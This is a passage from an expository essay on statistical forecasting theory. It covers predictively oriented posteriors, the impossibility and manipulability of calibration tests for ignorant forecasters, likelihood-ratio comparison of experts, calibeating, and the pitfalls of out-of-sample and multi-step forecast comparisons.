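The evidence for better forecasts is stronger. McLatchie and colleagues also predicted the redshifts (how far light has shifted towards longer wavelengths) of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. The Bayesian forecast intervals contained the true redshift less often than their nominal levels implied, especially at levels above 90%. The new method's intervals had much better coverage, and its forecasts had a lower log loss. If the model is true, the new posterior concentrates on the true parameter value, much as the Bayesian one does.

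The main drawback is that we can't easily update the posterior when a new observation arrives. A Bayesian multiplies the old posterior by the probability that each parameter value gave to the new observation. The new method can't do this, because the weight on one value depends on which observations the other values already explain. We have to solve the whole problem again using all the data. Solving it even once takes a lot of computation, and simple versions are infeasible for models with many parameters. This makes the method awkward for Dawid's setting, where a forecaster must issue a new forecast after every observation.

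### What the recovered parameter means

We can use these methods to answer questions about the process that produces the observations, such as the long-run average wait at a hospital or the share of defective parts in a batch. The completed data contain the answers, so we are uncertain about them only because some of the data are missing.

The problem is different when the parameter is a physical constant. Suppose the measurements centred on 2 and −2 come from two instruments measuring the same length in millimetres, relative to some reference, and nobody recorded which instrument took which measurement. If the instruments err by 2 millimetres in opposite directions, the true length is 0. The Bayesian posterior concentrates there, while the predictively oriented posterior puts almost no weight there, despite its much better forecasts. But if one instrument is accurate and the other reads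 4 millimetres too low, the true length is 2. The predictively oriented posterior then includes the true length, and the Bayesian posterior, still concentrated near 0, excludes it. The data are the same in both cases, so we need to know about the instruments to tell which posterior to trust.

Simulating more data does not help either. In the earlier example of an instrument with a fixed error, the simulated readings will contain the same error, so the martingale posterior will describe the true value plus the error.

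The same applies to causes. In the vitamin example, we could simulate a million more people who decide for themselves whether to take it and still not know whether it does anything. In a randomised trial, we can simulate more patients in each group, and the difference between the groups' long-run averages is the average effect of the treatment. But we can call it an effect only because the researchers assigned the treatment at random, and the forecasts would look the same if they had not.

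Rubin's approach to causal inference also treats the problem as one of missing data. For each patient, the missing observation is the outcome under the other treatment. Fong and colleagues mention this work as a related example of inference by filling in missing data. We could simulate the missing outcomes too, but we could never check them against real ones.

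## Is a record of forecasts enough to judge a model?

Two forecasters can have the same record and still disagree about a parameter, because their forecasts would have differed if the data had been different. Dawid's weak principle does not take that difference into account. A predictivist might accept this, since the principle concerns the quality of forecasts, not beliefs about parameters. But the record may not be enough even for judging forecasts, because people who know nothing about the weather can pass almost any test that uses only their forecasts and the outcomes.

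### Weather that defeats any forecaster

Dawid (1982) proved that coherent forecasters must be certain that they will be calibrated. In the same paper, he considered whether a forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, and thought it "doubtful although not impossible". Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that this is impossible for anyone whose forecasts follow a fixed rule.

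Suppose an opponent knows the rule and controls the weather. When the forecast probability of rain is x, the opponent makes it rain with probability x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast, and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. The opponent's probability never equals x, so any forecast that the rule makes infinitely often will fail to match the long-run frequency of rain on those days.

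Dawid's comment, *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*, describes a simpler opponent, who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and keeps it dry otherwise. Against Laplace's rule, the days alternate between dry and wet, and the forecasts are 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on, so it always rains when the forecast is below 1/2 and never when it is 1/2.

This does not contradict Dawid's theorem, because Laplace's rule gives endless alternation a probability of zero. But Belot (2013) argues in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* that such failures are not rare. Suppose two players take turns adding any finite number of days to a weather record. Whatever the first player adds, the second can copy Dawid's opponent for long enough to spoil the forecaster's calibration again on every turn. Topologists call a property of such records typical if the second player can always force it.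 Belot concludes that Bayesians are certain they will be well calibrated, even though they typically fail to be in this sense.

But this sense of "typical" has little to do with probability. In a series of coin tosses, the second player could also add enough heads, and then enough tails, to keep the frequency of heads from ever converging. By this standard, even the law of large numbers typically fails for a fair coin.

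### Calibration without knowledge

The opponent wins by knowing each forecast before choosing the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that forecasters can prevent this by choosing their forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know the odds of each forecast, but must choose the weather without knowing which one will be drawn.

The proof in their later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), treats forecasting as a game that lasts a fixed number of days. The forecaster can give the chance of rain only as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. For each of these values, we take the squared difference between the value and the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster used it. The forecaster's loss, called the calibration score, is the average of these squared differences, weighted by the number of days the forecaster used each value.

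Suppose the opponent must announce the probability of choosing each possible sequence of weather. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and round it to the nearest 10%. Rounding changes the forecast by at most 0.05, so over many days the calibration score is at most about 0.0025. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in a finite game of this kind, players who can randomise gain nothing from knowing their opponent's odds in advance. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does just as well on average without the announcement, whatever the weather.

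Allowing only multiples of 10% limits how well the forecaster can do. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) proves that if the possible forecasts stay at least 0.1 apart, an opponent can prevent the errors from disappearing. The forecaster has to use finer and finer gradations to achieve perfect calibration in the long run.

Foster and Vohra report that later work extended their result to any countable collection of rules for selecting days. This includes Dawid's strictest test, which uses every rule a computer program could follow. Passing that test eventually requires something close to knowledge. Suppose a program could calculate the true chance of rain from past weather. It could then pick out the days when the true chance was about 70% but the ignorant forecaster said 50%. There can be only finitely many such days, by the argument Dawid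 used to show that calibrated forecasters converge. The ignorant forecaster must therefore approach the true probabilities, though this could take impractically long.

### Tests that use only the record

A forecaster can pass a weaker test without randomising. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider a test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. An ignorant forecaster starts with 50%, then says 100% whenever the sum of their past forecasts is below the number of wet days so far, and 0% whenever it is above. The sum never differs from the number of wet days by more than half a day, so after 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.0005 of the frequency of rain. The forecasts are useless, and their log loss becomes infinite after the first mistake.

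In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test, however strict, that meets two conditions. The test must end after a fixed number of days and depend only on the forecasts and outcomes. It must also be fair to experts, meaning that someone who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are.

The proof again treats the test as a game. Suppose the test passes a true expert at least 95% of the time. An opponent could choose at random among many weather processes, but this mixture is itself a weather process. A forecaster who knew the mixture could announce its probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time. By a version of the minimax theorem, some randomized forecasting strategy also passes 95% of the time for every possible sequence of weather.

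Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests that can go on forever, as long as any rejection comes after finitely many days and depends only on the record so far. The ignorant forecaster's chance of passing such a test can be as close to 95% as we like. The result covers calibration tests and some tests based on likelihood ratios.

Betting against the forecaster does not avoid the problem if the forecaster knows the gambler's strategy. Suppose the gambler buys tickets below £0.40 and sells them above it, betting less as the price approaches £0.40. The forecaster can announce a 40% chance of rain, and the gambler will bet nothing. If the gambler would buy at every price, the forecaster can announce 100%, so that a ticket costs £1 and can't make a profit. A gambler who switches abruptly from buying to selling is harder to counter, but the forecaster can choose randomly between prices just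 above and just below the switch.

These results assume that the forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose each test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy is guaranteed a positive chance of passing every fair test of this kind. The results also concern people who forecast strategically. An ordinary regression model does not adjust its forecasts to suit the test, so we can still learn something from its calibration. We should be more suspicious if its designer kept revising it until it passed.

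### Asking for more than the record

Some tests do expose ignorant forecasters, but they require a complete theory at the start, including what the forecaster would say after every possible sequence of weather. The economists Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proposed the first such test in 2006. They assign each theory a set of sequences that has probability one under that theory but is topologically small. The theory fails if the actual weather is outside its set. An expert with the true theory will almost certainly pass, while someone choosing a theory at random cannot guarantee passing for every sequence of weather. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents another test that resists this kind of manipulation.

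These tests violate Dawid's weak principle. They can reject a theory today partly because of what it predicts for the day after tomorrow if it rains tomorrow, before anyone knows whether it will rain. Two forecasters with identical records could therefore get different results. The tests are hardly practical, because they may take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster, but they show that hypothetical forecasts can contain useful information.

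A tester who is willing to make assumptions can restrict which theories are allowed. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) allow only theories from which a forecaster can eventually learn enough to make sharp predictions about long-run frequencies. The forecaster has to name a date by which this will have happened. For example, someone who believes the coin model could promise that after 10,000 tosses they will predict the frequency of heads in the next 10,000 to within a few percentage points. An ignorant forecaster then can't avoid commitment by adjusting the forecast after each toss.

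The tester can also start with a prior over weather processes and check whether the forecaster gives the data a higher probability than the tester's own Bayesian forecasts do. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that such a test can usually separate informed from uninformed experts. The test can wrongly reject an informed expert when the tester learns the true probabilities quickly, because the expert then has little chance to outperform the tester.

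Another approach relies on limits to computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test in which the outcomes may encode a large number followed by its factors. The test rejects forecasters who fail to give the correct factors a high probability when they appear. A forecaster who doesn't know how the outcomes are generated could still pass, but would need a fast way to factor large numbers.

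### Comparing two forecasters

Comparing two forecasters is much safer if one of them is informed. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved that a test based on the likelihood ratio will either identify the informed forecaster or show that the other's forecasts were close to the informed ones. The test needs only a fixed number of observations for any chosen level of reliability, and no hypothetical forecasts.

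To see why a rival helps, suppose that each day's chance of rain is either 10% or 90%, with equal probability. The expert knows which it is, but the ignorant forecaster does not and always says 50%. Without the expert's information, the weather looks exactly like tosses of a fair coin, so any fair test of the ignorant forecaster alone is likely to pass them. But their log loss is one bit per day, while the expert's averages 0.47 bits. After 20 days, the expert leads by an average of 10.6 bits, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1,570.

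Randomising doesn't help the ignorant forecaster here. If the expert's probabilities are correct, the limit on a gambler's winnings applies to any rival who forecasts without knowing the next outcome. Such a rival has at most a 5% chance of ever assigning the data 20 times the probability that the expert assigns.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, prove that the likelihood ratio is essentially the only comparison that meets three conditions. The comparison must treat the forecasters symmetrically, must not strongly favour a forecaster who gave the observed kind of data a much lower probability than the other did, and must allow a forecaster who gave such data a much higher probability some chance of winning. This supports Dawid's practice of comparing models by accumulated log loss, since the difference between two models' totals is the logarithm of their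 likelihood ratio.

A model can win a comparison without being good. In an example from Kavaler and Smorodinsky, the true chance of rain is 50%, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. The 60% forecaster should win, but both are wrong. We also can't judge a model by its total loss without knowing how predictable the data are. A loss of one bit per toss is the best possible for a fair coin, but very poor for a coin that alternates between heads and tails.

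Foster and Vohra add that if a strategic forecaster knows both the rival's method and how the two will be compared, the comparison is a known test, so the earlier impossibility results apply. They also cite a result that if none of the forecasters is informed, each can still produce false forecasts that pass a test designed to pick out an informed one. A reliable comparison therefore needs at least one good candidate, and beating a weak rival is poor evidence that a model is good.

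### Calibration and skill

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise by the Brier score, which we can split into two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

The refinement score measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. Suppose rainy and dry days alternate. Someone who always predicts correctly and someone who always says 50% both have a calibration score of zero. The first has a refinement score of 0 and the second has 0.25, because only the first separates the rainy days from the dry ones. An ignorant forecaster can guarantee a good calibration score but not a good refinement score.

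Foster and Hart also show how to correct a forecaster's calibration without losing the information in the forecasts. Suppose someone says 70% before every rainy day and 30% before every dry one, for a Brier score of 0.09. We can replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on past days with the same forecast. After one rainy day and one dry day, the new forecasts are always correct. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", because the corrected forecasts' Brier score is eventually no worse than the original forecasts' refinement score.

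*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines whether these guarantees depend on using squared error. Calibration does not, because forecasts that are calibrated under the Brier score are also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. As a result, people who act on calibrated forecasts will not regret trusting them in the long run. For example, someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 40% could not have done noticeably better by always leaving it at home on days when the forecast was 60%. This is true even if the forecaster knows nothing about the weather, although a better forecaster could help that person more.

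However, calibeating can succeed under the Brier score and fail under another bounded proper rule, even when both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because scoring rules can differ in which forecasts they rank as more informative. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster knows the weather for certain on 32% of days and gives a 50% chance of rain on the rest, while another gives either a 20% or an 80% chance every day, and both are calibrated. The second has the better Brier score (0.16 against 0.17), but the first has the better log loss (0.68 bits against 0.72). Anyone comparing models therefore still has to choose a scoring rule, even after checking their calibration.

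The 2026 guarantees do not cover log loss, because it has no upper limit. If a forecaster gives a 0% chance of rain on each of a million days and it rains on one of them, the forecaster has almost perfect calibration but an infinite log loss.

### Does a forecast comparison waste data?

Even when a comparison of forecasts is safe, there may be a better way to compare the models that produced them. In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test of whether two sets of forecasts have the same expected loss. The test divides the average difference in loss by an estimate of its standard error. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold complained that economists had mostly used the test to compare models instead of forecasts.

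Researchers who compare models by their forecasts typically fit each model to the first part of a data set and forecast the rest as if they had not seen it. Diebold objected that if we have the models and all the data, we can compare the models more effectively using the whole sample. He also denied that splitting the data reliably prevents overfitting, because an analyst can try many models and report the one that forecasts the second part best. But he thought such exercises useful for learning how well models would have forecast in the past. If all we have is the forecasts, as with a survey of professional forecasters, we have to compare those.

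Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, showed what such a comparison measures. The Wald statistic is the square of an estimate divided by its variance. In the earlier pair of models for a mean, with a variance of 1, it is Wₙ = nx̄² after n measurements. Suppose we forecast each measurement y using either 0 or the average so far, and let e be the error from using the average. A little algebra shows that the free model's advantage in squared error on measurement t is exactly

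y² − e² = Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁ − e²/t.

If we use the first m measurements only for training and add up the advantage over the rest, nearly all the Wald statistics cancel. When the mean is close to 0, e² averages about 1, so the total is approximately

Wₙ − Wₘ − ln(n/m).

The comparison therefore subtracts the evidence in the training data from the evidence in the whole sample. The stronger the evidence in the training data that the mean is not 0, the more we subtract. Hansen and Timmermann proved that a similar relation holds in large samples for nested regression models.

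The subtraction can make a real effect harder to detect. Suppose the true mean is 0.28 and we have 100 measurements. A 5% test based on Wₙ detects the effect 80% of the time. If we instead train on the first 50 and run a 5% test on the difference in squared error over the other 50, we detect it about 62% of the time.

This criticism applies less to Dawid's method, which scores every observation. With a standard normal prior for the mean, accumulated log loss depends on the same full-sample statistic Wₙ. The method selects the free model 74% of the time in this example, and only 3% of the time if the mean is 0. Fong and Holmes suggest discarding the early forecasts to reduce the influence of the prior, but doing so wastes data.

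### When the record reveals more

Diebold's argument works best when the models are correct and their parameters stay the same. Suppose instead that the mean is 0.6 for the first 50 measurements and 0 for the next 50. The overall average is about 0.3, three standard errors from 0, so a full-sample test will usually favour the free model. But if we train on the first half and forecast the second, the free model's total squared error is higher by about 9.8 on average, which correctly shows that the free model has become worse.

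We could also use the full sample to test for a change in the mean, but we would have to think of doing so. We can see a decline in accuracy in the record of forecasts without specifying its cause, especially if we look at how the losses change over time and not only at their total.

Comparing forecasts also requires no formula to correct for optimism, whereas AIC's correction is too small if the model assumes too little variance. The Wald test checks whether the mean is exactly 0, which may not matter to a forecaster, since a model that fixes the mean at 0 can forecast better even when the true mean is only close to 0. With a more powerful test, we still would not know which model to use for the next forecast.

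### Forecasting a week ahead

Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that his theory seems to require one-step forecasts. His calibration theorem relies on the errors being uncorrelated, which follows if we learn each outcome before making the next forecast.

If we forecast each day's outcome a week ahead, we learn that outcome only after forecasting the six days that follow. The same unexpected event can therefore affect the errors for days less than a week apart. The average error still tends to zero, because each error can be correlated with at most 12 others, those for the six days on either side. But we can no longer calculate from the forecasts alone how much the average should vary.

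For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed each Monday to decide whether the whole week will be rainy or dry. The correct forecast seven days ahead is always 50%. Over 50 weeks, the usual Z test at the 5% level, which treats the 350 errors as uncorrelated, would reject these correct forecasts 48% of the time. If the coin were tossed every day instead, to decide only that day's weather, the correct forecasts would still be 50%, but the test would reject them only about 5% of the time. The test's behaviour now depends on the process behind the forecasts, which violates Dawid's strong principle.

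Comparisons also become less reliable. Suppose a rival who knows nothing forecasts a 90% chance of rain for every day of the coming week. If it rains all week, multiplying the daily likelihood ratios counts one lucky guess as seven separate successes and gives 1.8⁷, or 61 to 1, in the rival's favour. A ratio this large occurs half the time here, but would occur at most 1.6% of the time with one-step forecasts.

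One remedy is to use only the forecasts for Mondays. By the time we forecast next Monday's weather, we know the outcomes of all the earlier Monday forecasts, so the original argument applies again. We can do the same for each of the other days, but the seven results are not independent, so we can't combine them as if they were. The Diebold–Mariano test instead estimates the correlations from the record. It assumes that the difference in losses behaves in a stable way over time, which is the kind of assumption about the process that Dawid wanted to avoid.

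Choosing a model on its one-step forecasts and then using it to forecast a week ahead works if the model is true, but a false model can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose each day's temperature differs from the long-run average by 0.9 times the previous day's difference, plus noise with variance 1. One model predicts that the temperature will stay as it is today, and another always predicts the long-run average. The first model's expected squared error is 1.05 one day ahead and 5.49 a week ahead, while the second's is 5.26 at both ranges. The first is therefore far better one day ahead but slightly worse a week ahead.
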